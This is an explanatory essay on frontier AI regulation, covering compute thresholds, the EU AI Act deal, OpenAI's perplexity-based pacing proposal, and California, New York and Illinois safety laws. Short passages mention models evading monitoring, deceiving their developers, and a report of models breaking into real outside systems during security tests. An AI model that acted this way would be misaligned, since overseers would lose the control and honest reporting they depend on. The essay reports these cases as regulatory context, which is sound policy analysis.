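In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 co-authors from universities and think tanks, as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that abilities that might endanger public safety can appear without warning during a model's training and are hard to remove afterwards, and that a model can spread beyond anyone's control once somebody copies it. It proposed safety standards, reports to government and perhaps licences, with risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release.

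Regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they need a way to decide in advance which projects the rules will cover. The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models by dangerous abilities, but suggests the computing power used in training ("compute") as a simple stand-in and gives 10^26 operations as an example.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. A company can estimate the total for a training run from its hardware:

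operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at a precision common in training. The chips average 40 per cent of that speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the run uses 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 6 × 10^25 operations. It would pass 10^25 on the fifteenth day and, if it continued, 10^26 on the 145th.

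A company that doesn't want to rely on chip records can estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of words it trains on), and then by six. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

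The argument for using computing power as a measure of danger has three steps. First, more compute makes a model better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows. Second, better prediction tends to bring other abilities, such as writing code, though nobody can predict exactly when each will appear. Third, some of those abilities are dangerous in the hands of some users. The first step is well supported, but the last is weak because danger also depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards surround it.

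In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute has an unusual combination of merits as a threshold: it correlates with risk, a company knows it before training begins, outsiders can check it against chip purchases and cloud bills, and it costs so much that a threshold spares small developers. They also called it a crude proxy. They thought regulators should use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and shouldn't rely on it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

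### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

In October 2023, three months after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to include the results of the companies' safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gave no derivation for either figure. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already published the 10^26 figure, but that doesn't prove the order took it from there. By outside estimates, no model had yet reached 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was trained with about 2 × 10^25.

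Both figures were provisional, because the order told the Commerce Department to write its own technical definition and keep it up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) noted the following month in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the revocation may also have permanently stalled the department's proposed reporting rule.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The European Commission later explained that this figure captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. EU officials had therefore set their threshold just below the best existing models, while US officials had set theirs, 10^26 in the 2023 executive order, just above them. Neither group had measured how dangerous a model becomes at either threshold. The largest Llama 3.1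 model falls between the two, so it is subject to extra duties in Europe but would not have met the American threshold.

California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act both adopted the earlier threshold of 10^26 operations, and both reserve their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two states with Illinois, which has also enacted oversight of the most powerful models.

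### The December 2023 negotiation

No EU institution's opening position included a compute threshold. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its intended use, but general-purpose models have no single intended use. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made this gap obvious, the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a "foundation model", whatever its size. That autumn, negotiators moved towards tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

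In November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, asking the EU to regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, without penalties at first. France and Germany each had a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI: Mistral AI in Paris, which had taken on France's former digital minister Cédric O as an adviser, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies feared that duties on models would fall hardest on firms without large legal departments.

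In an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *通用人工智能监管决策研究*, 王 (2025) compared legislative drafts, company position papers and records of lobbying meetings, and concluded that the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha changed the outcome. EU legislators had resisted intensive lobbying by large multinational companies until June 2023, but made large concessions within six months of the two start-ups entering the debate. 王 attributes this to the start-ups' access to their own governments, the greater credibility of their technical information and their fit with the EU's wish for technological independence.

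The timing supports this account, but it does not distinguish the start-ups' influence from that of their larger rivals. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also wanted lighter rules for models, so they benefited from any concession a European company won. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended it as an independent European champion. The governments also had their own reasons to favour a national industry.

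Negotiators settled the rules on models during the first night of the final talks, held from 6 to 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has the abilities that define this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. 王 says that developers of most models are only encouraged to regulate themselves, which understates the duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

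The tiers brought the Act closer to the academic argument than Parliament's text had been, because Anderljung and his co-authors had wanted rules for only a few very capable models. But the start-ups and their governments had pushed the law this way for the sake of competitiveness, a reason the scholars had not given. The talks were closed, and the public record doesn't show who proposed 10^25 or which alternatives the negotiators considered. The recital on the subject explains why compute is a useful measure but not why the threshold was set at that figure.

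### From a filter to a legal line

A threshold used as a filter picks out models, which somebody then examines to see whether they are dangerous. The laws differ in how much of that examination they keep.

| | US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | EU AI Act | California's law of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Effect of passing it | A duty to report | A presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may contest | The model is a "frontier model" |
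| Can officials bring in a model below it? | Only by rewriting the definition | Yes, the Commission can designate one | No |
| Who can change the figure | The Commerce Department | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency |

The executive order came closest to using computing power only as a filter, since its main effect was to give information to officials, who could then decide what to do. The AI Act attaches duties to the threshold, but a harmless model above it can be exempted, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it based on benchmark results, the number of business users and other evidence. This is fairly close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, although they published after the deal on the Act.

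California's legislators kept the computing threshold but dropped the further review by officials. In the worked example, a company that stops training after 144 days has used 9.95 × 10^25 operations and has not made a frontier model, but it would have made one by training for another day. The danger does not change on that day, and officials cannot apply the law to the smaller model, however capable it proves to be. A legislature might reasonably prefer this arrangement, because a company can tell in advance whether the law applies, and officials with the power to designate models might use it arbitrarily. But the scholars defended the threshold as a way to choose which models to examine, and the law does not provide for examining models below it.

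The count is also less exact than it appears in a statute. If the chips in the example had run at 35 per cent of their top speed and the company had assumed 40, it would have overstated its total by a seventh. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations might be slightly over the European threshold.

### Objections to the proxy

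In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then ran the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that sells language models, published the best-known attack on compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds then in force were likely to fail. She had earlier co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, though each co-author did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

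One of Sara Hooker's objections to compute thresholds is that smaller models regularly overtake larger ones as developers improve their data and methods. In 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. Hooker also objected that a single threshold does not suit every kind of model. A model of protein sequences may be dangerous at a small size, while a model that handles many languages needs more compute without being more dangerous. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but made no allowance for multilingual models. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds each year to the models being released and combining several measures of risk in an index.

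In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and gives better results when it reasons for longer. Two customers with the same model can therefore get quite different abilities from it, depending on how much computation they use for each answer. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, so an answer of 100,000 tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters takes 1.4 × 10^16 operations. That is tiny compared with the 10^26 threshold, and the laws ignore it anyway because they count only the operations used to build the model.

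Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a different problem because it can add capability with little computing power. Early in 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took an open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 10^19 operations under the assumptions of the earlier example, which is a ten-millionth of the American threshold. With extra reasoning at run time, the model beat an early version of o1 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

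Skill at mathematics competitions is not a danger to the public, and Muennighoff's team relied on two models that companies had trained at great expense. A law whose threshold covers those companies can still require them to guard against copying if they are within its jurisdiction. Lawmakers have also tried to account for models built with the help of larger ones. The AI Act's recital counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data toward the threshold, but does not mention those used to train the teacher model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which is far more than Muennighoff's team would have spent.

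### A cheap line that somebody must move

Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds while accepting that compute can be a poor proxy for danger. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI ("substantive" regulation) from rules about the procedures developers must follow ("process" regulation), such as registration and reporting. Banning a use of every model above a threshold would need careful study of the benefits and drawbacks. But if companies only have to register models above the threshold, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork, and the government learns what companies are building. Casper and colleagues also argue that compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

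This answers Hooker well when the duty is light, but less well as legislators attach heavier duties to the threshold. It also depends on the threshold being updated when necessary. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held for the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026, about 4 × 10^24 operations would now be enough to match the performance that took 10^26 when President Biden signed his order. A model trained with the smaller amount would fall below even the European threshold.

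On this reasoning the thresholds should come down, but others want them raised because the number of models above a fixed line keeps growing. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A regulator with a small staff cannot examine that many closely, and many of them will be far behind the best. Lawmakers who care about a fixed level of danger should therefore lower the threshold, while those who want to watch the few most capable models should raise it. The AI Act's recitals mention algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to adjust the figure, without settling which aim should guide the adjustment.

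Reviews in 2025 mostly kept to the middle position of using compute alongside other evidence. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, again recommended it as an initial filter. That June, experts commissioned by California's governor reported that training compute was the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but that for most purposes it worked best combined with other measures.

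In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably less. This total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A commenter inferred that Anthropic's largest models probably still exceeded that threshold. If so, the company remains a frontier developer in California, but the state's rules for each frontier model would not apply to its other releases, although Anthropic counts some of these among the models that advanced the state of the art. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters might already be too late.

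### Pacing by perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure. Perplexity records how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A tester feeds the model a passage and notes the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. With *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity would be 0.92. Its perplexity would be 2.5, as if the model had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both measures.

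Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge below 0.8. He asked the leading companies to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

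OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted companies to agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a "speed limit", but one based on time, under which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

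Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that more compute produces a better model. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model's perplexity score will improve even though its operation count stays low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, and himself calls it a good candidate for one of several such metrics.

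Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the physicist whose 2020 paper had related compute to prediction error, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own curve and praised the measure as a research tool, but found three faults in it as the basis for a limit. The faults appear in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

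Perplexity describes the model after its first stage of training, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) also highlights this comparison. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, at 0.876, and scored 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The compute thresholds in the AI Act and the California law do better because they count the operations used in reinforcement learning.

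Kaplan's next objection is that the test score is easy to game. A company can shift it by changing how it arranges the training or formats the test. Companies usually want good scores, but under a limit they would benefit from poor ones, which are easier to produce. Each company also measures with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their scores. A regulator who wanted a single figure for every company would need a shared test that no company could tune its training to.

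The third fault is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

This matters more for Pachocki's limits than for a filter. In Casper and colleagues' terms, a limit is substantive because it stops a company from building something. A wrong measurement therefore either blocks a harmless model or permits a dangerous one. However, Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. The commitments would also be voluntary, so companies could correct a bad limit faster than a legislature could.

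Kaplan would track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than operations or perplexity, but they are much harder for an outsider to check. An official can compare a reported compute total with a company's chip purchases, but would need the company's cooperation and access to the model to find out whether the model can evade monitoring.

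## California's frontier AI bills and the demand for evidence

A threshold determines which models a law covers, but legislators must still decide what the developers of those models have to do. California's legislature has given two different answers. In August 2024 it passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and face legal action if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later the legislature passed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their precautions, and Newsom signed it. Between the two bills, scholars argued about how much evidence of danger a legislature needs before it acts.

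### From open letters to a bill

The argument for SB 1047 starts from a forecast that future models may help someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid, or may do serious damage on their own. The developer profits from a release, but other people would bear most of the loss if it went badly, and no court could make a bankrupt company pay for thousands of deaths. The developer should therefore have to take precautions in advance and answer for carelessness. In early 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that tort law, under which people sue for injuries, could give developers an incentive to be careful if courts awarded punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been far worse.

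Legislators heard less about this reasoning than about who endorsed the forecast. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis that members of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection received before a June hearing, quoted three open letters. In one, employees of AI companies warned that their employers had financial reasons to avoid oversight. In another, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The third, a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

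The letters showed that well-informed people were worried, but were weak support for any particular remedy. The Center's sentence contains no remedy, and the staff did not quote the passage of the pause letter that called for audits and liability.

In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill. The three sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The same knowledge broker had therefore collected the experts' signatures and promoted the remedy. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, and gave up his stake after critics pointed out that mandatory audits might benefit the company.

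Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also signed the Center's sentence. But their companies opposed the bill, as did Meta, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a company would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted version. Before release, the company would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological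 weapon and damage of at least $500 million from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the company from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can coach a biology student through growing a dangerous virus, as no website could. Rival companies use filters to block such answers, but this company doesn't, because the filters also turn away paying researchers. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how both compared with similar developers' practice. The company would very probably have lost. The attorney general could have sought a court order against the release before anybody fell ill. If the release caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety,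 he could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

Part of this duty already existed in California's Civil Code, which, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* notes, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Victims could therefore sue a careless AI developer without any new law. The bill would have added an enforcer who could act before anyone was injured and a written record that courts could examine.

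### The amendments

The June committee made the bill stricter in several places. An earlier version let developers exempt themselves by certifying, before training, that a model would have no dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could know this about a model that did not exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to meet the full set of duties. It also rewrote a clause that excluded any harm someone could have caused almost as easily without the model. Committee staff had noticed that, under this clause, the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them without it.

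In August, after Anthropic had written to propose changes, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made larger concessions. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, an office that would have accredited auditors and reviewed companies' certificates, but kept a nine-member board with fewer powers. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

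The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was closer to the scholars' argument than it looks. Weil's case rested on reasonable care, a standard from accident law that Colorado's 2024 law also borrowed. A company has to demonstrate reasonable assurance beforehand, which is hard when nobody agrees which tests would be enough.

### Scholars on both sides, and the veto

In August, Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a joint letter supporting the bill as light regulation for the size of the risk. The same week, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an article arguing that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that its shutdown duty would discourage companies from sharing models openly, which universities depend on.

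The objection about shutdown was partly out of date, because the June committee had already limited the duty to copies that the developer controls. Her point about changes that other people make to a model was stronger, and the committee's staff had raised it too. A developer stayed responsible for a modified copy unless somebody retrained it with nearly a third of the computation that defined a covered model. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 had reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of changes, but the final text kept the computation threshold and added only a cost threshold of $10 million.

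Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that any state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

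Newsom's point about small models is correct. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so cheap models would have stayed outside the law. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. His complaint that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings belongs to the debate about software that decides on jobs and loans. It doesn't suit a general model that can teach virology, because the developer doesn't know which customers will ask it to.

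Newsom had the authority to veto the bill and did so openly. He mentioned considerations against it, including that California was home, by his count, to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not discuss the duty of reasonable care itself. Wiener, quoted by Courthouse News, called the veto a setback for everyone who thinks AI developers need oversight.

### How much evidence is enough

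Some scholars shared Newsom's demand for empirical evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with 16 co-authors, including Li. They argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine and a library.

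There are good reasons for this position. A legislature that acts on a wrong forecast may burden companies needlessly and find the law hard to repeal. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Arvind Narayanan, one of the co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

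Casper and colleagues, whose defence of compute thresholds came up in the previous section, reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. And a record without accidents is poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

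Casper and colleagues add that industry has used the demand for proof before. They print three anonymous quotations, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a physicist writing on climate change in 1990, and Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and ask readers to match them to their sources. The similarity is striking but does not prove much. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas in 2024 nobody had strong evidence that a language model could cause mass casualties, so the same words can be an evasion in one case and a fair description in the other.

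Most usefully, they apply their distinction between substantive and process rules to the demand for evidence. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as those on risk assessments, whistleblowers and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence. Companies won't produce it unprompted, since lawyers routinely warn engineers that a written note about a danger may come up in a lawsuit. The paper lists 15 such rules. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government institute for studying AI.

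By this test, SB 1047 had two kinds of provision, and the veto blocked both. The protocol, audits and incident reports would have produced evidence, while the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have committed the state to a restriction. The bill also included the idea behind one of the 15 rules, which would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers.

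Casper and colleagues also attacked the other side's independence. Five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Li's World Labs. In October 2024 the 17 added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and were writing in a personal capacity, but they still did not name the companies. Bommasani was not one of the five. He later acknowledged the concern about industry's influence on AI research in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), citing Casper and colleagues, and said that conferences could manage it as they manage conflicts of interest in peer review.

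The omission was a fault, because a legislative aide would read the article differently knowing that a Meta executive had helped write it. But the argument should still be judged on its reasons, as should the argument for SB 1047 despite Hendrycks's stake in a testing company. The two camps were also closer than the quarrel suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for a high standard of evidence only for committal policy, and their article also favoured looking into transparency requirements. In July 2025 most of them published a second article, in *Science*, which argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. By then they were close to their critics' position.

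### The governor's experts and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked experts to help the state "develop workable guardrails" (The Japan Times, 2024). The group's leaders were Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Bommasani was a lead writer. Newsom had thus chosen people who had publicly argued for more evidence, including one who had opposed the vetoed bill.

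Their report was less cautious than that might suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, takes no position on any bill. It proposes a "trust but verify" approach that lets companies design their own precautions but requires transparency, protects whistleblowers, collects reports of incidents and encourages outside testing. It even uses the tobacco industry as a warning of what happens when companies keep their research to themselves, a comparison Casper and colleagues had made a few months earlier.

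Liability got less attention. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that insurance could complement clear tort liability but not replace it. By then, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, already left liability out. He had introduced it in early 2025, before the experts published their draft, with protections for whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he added transparency duties that followed their report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that month that SB 53 and comparable bills in other states had all moved away from SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability. The veto and the campaign before it therefore probably had more to do with leaving out liability than the experts did.

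Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it measures and reduces such risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and it may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

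The company with the virology model would be in a much better position under SB 53, which measures it against its own statements, than under SB 1047, which would have measured it against what a careful developer would do. If the company promised filters in its framework and released the model without them, the attorney general could seek a fine. If it made no such promise, it could lawfully release the model without filters, provided that it reported its test results honestly. It could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

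That is a significant loss, but the law does produce evidence. It implements roughly half of the measures on Casper and colleagues' list, including risk assessments, descriptions of security measures, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A published framework could also help a victim who sues for ordinary negligence by showing a court what the company knew and what its competitors were doing.

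The evidence collected under SB 53 has gaps. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In September 2026 Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). Nobody was hurt, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so it is doubtful that SB 53 required a report of any of them. SB 1047 came closer to covering them, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own initiative in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm.

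In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), an article for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell concluded that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The final version dropped the July version's requirement for independent audits from 2030. John Bailey takes the opposite view in *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can and because transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. This is a good defence of SB 53 as a first law, but a weaker one if legislators never look at what the disclosures contain.

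The fullest study of that problem is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed, and treats SB 53 as a way out because the law will inform later ones. But it also concludes that California needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure it hears about serious incidents. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI. The report lists these moves beside the names, unlike the 2024 article.

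### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shifted from liability to transparency on its way into law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the agreed text mostly follows California's SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as already "replicated" in New York.

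Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Take reasonable care; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in California | A safety framework, with an outside check |
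| Testing | Before release, with records that let others repeat it | Developer chooses the tests | Developer chooses the tests | Developer's framework describes the tests |
| Disclosure | Redacted protocol and audit report | Framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | Framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
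| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The penalties shrank as well. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused harm could have cost the developer of a $100 million model up to $10 million, and the developer of a $1 billion model up to $100 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework. New York's legislature had voted for penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeated violations, but the amended act reduces them to $1 million and $3 million.

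The Illinois audits restore part of what California gave up. SB 53 relies on the developer's own account of whether it kept its promises, and an auditor can contradict that account. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares auditors of AI developers to financial accounting firms that investigate and verify. But accountants have detailed standards for what a company must record, while frontier developers write most of their own standards. An auditor could catch the virology company if it had promised filters and left them out. If it had promised none, the auditor would have little to object to, and there would still be nobody to decide whether a careful company would have released the model at all, a question SB 1047 would have put to a judge.

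If several years of audit reports show that most developers test for the same dangers and use similar safeguards, courts may find it easier to decide what reasonable care means. New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that the audits' usefulness will depend on how precisely the state specifies them and on whether anyone checks the auditors.

### Drafts in Congress

The state laws may not last long enough to produce such a record. In June 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, published a blueprint for federal legislation. The blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that already complies in California would then face one set of rules with few new duties.

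Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave alone laws on their use (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). The draft uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost about 30 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

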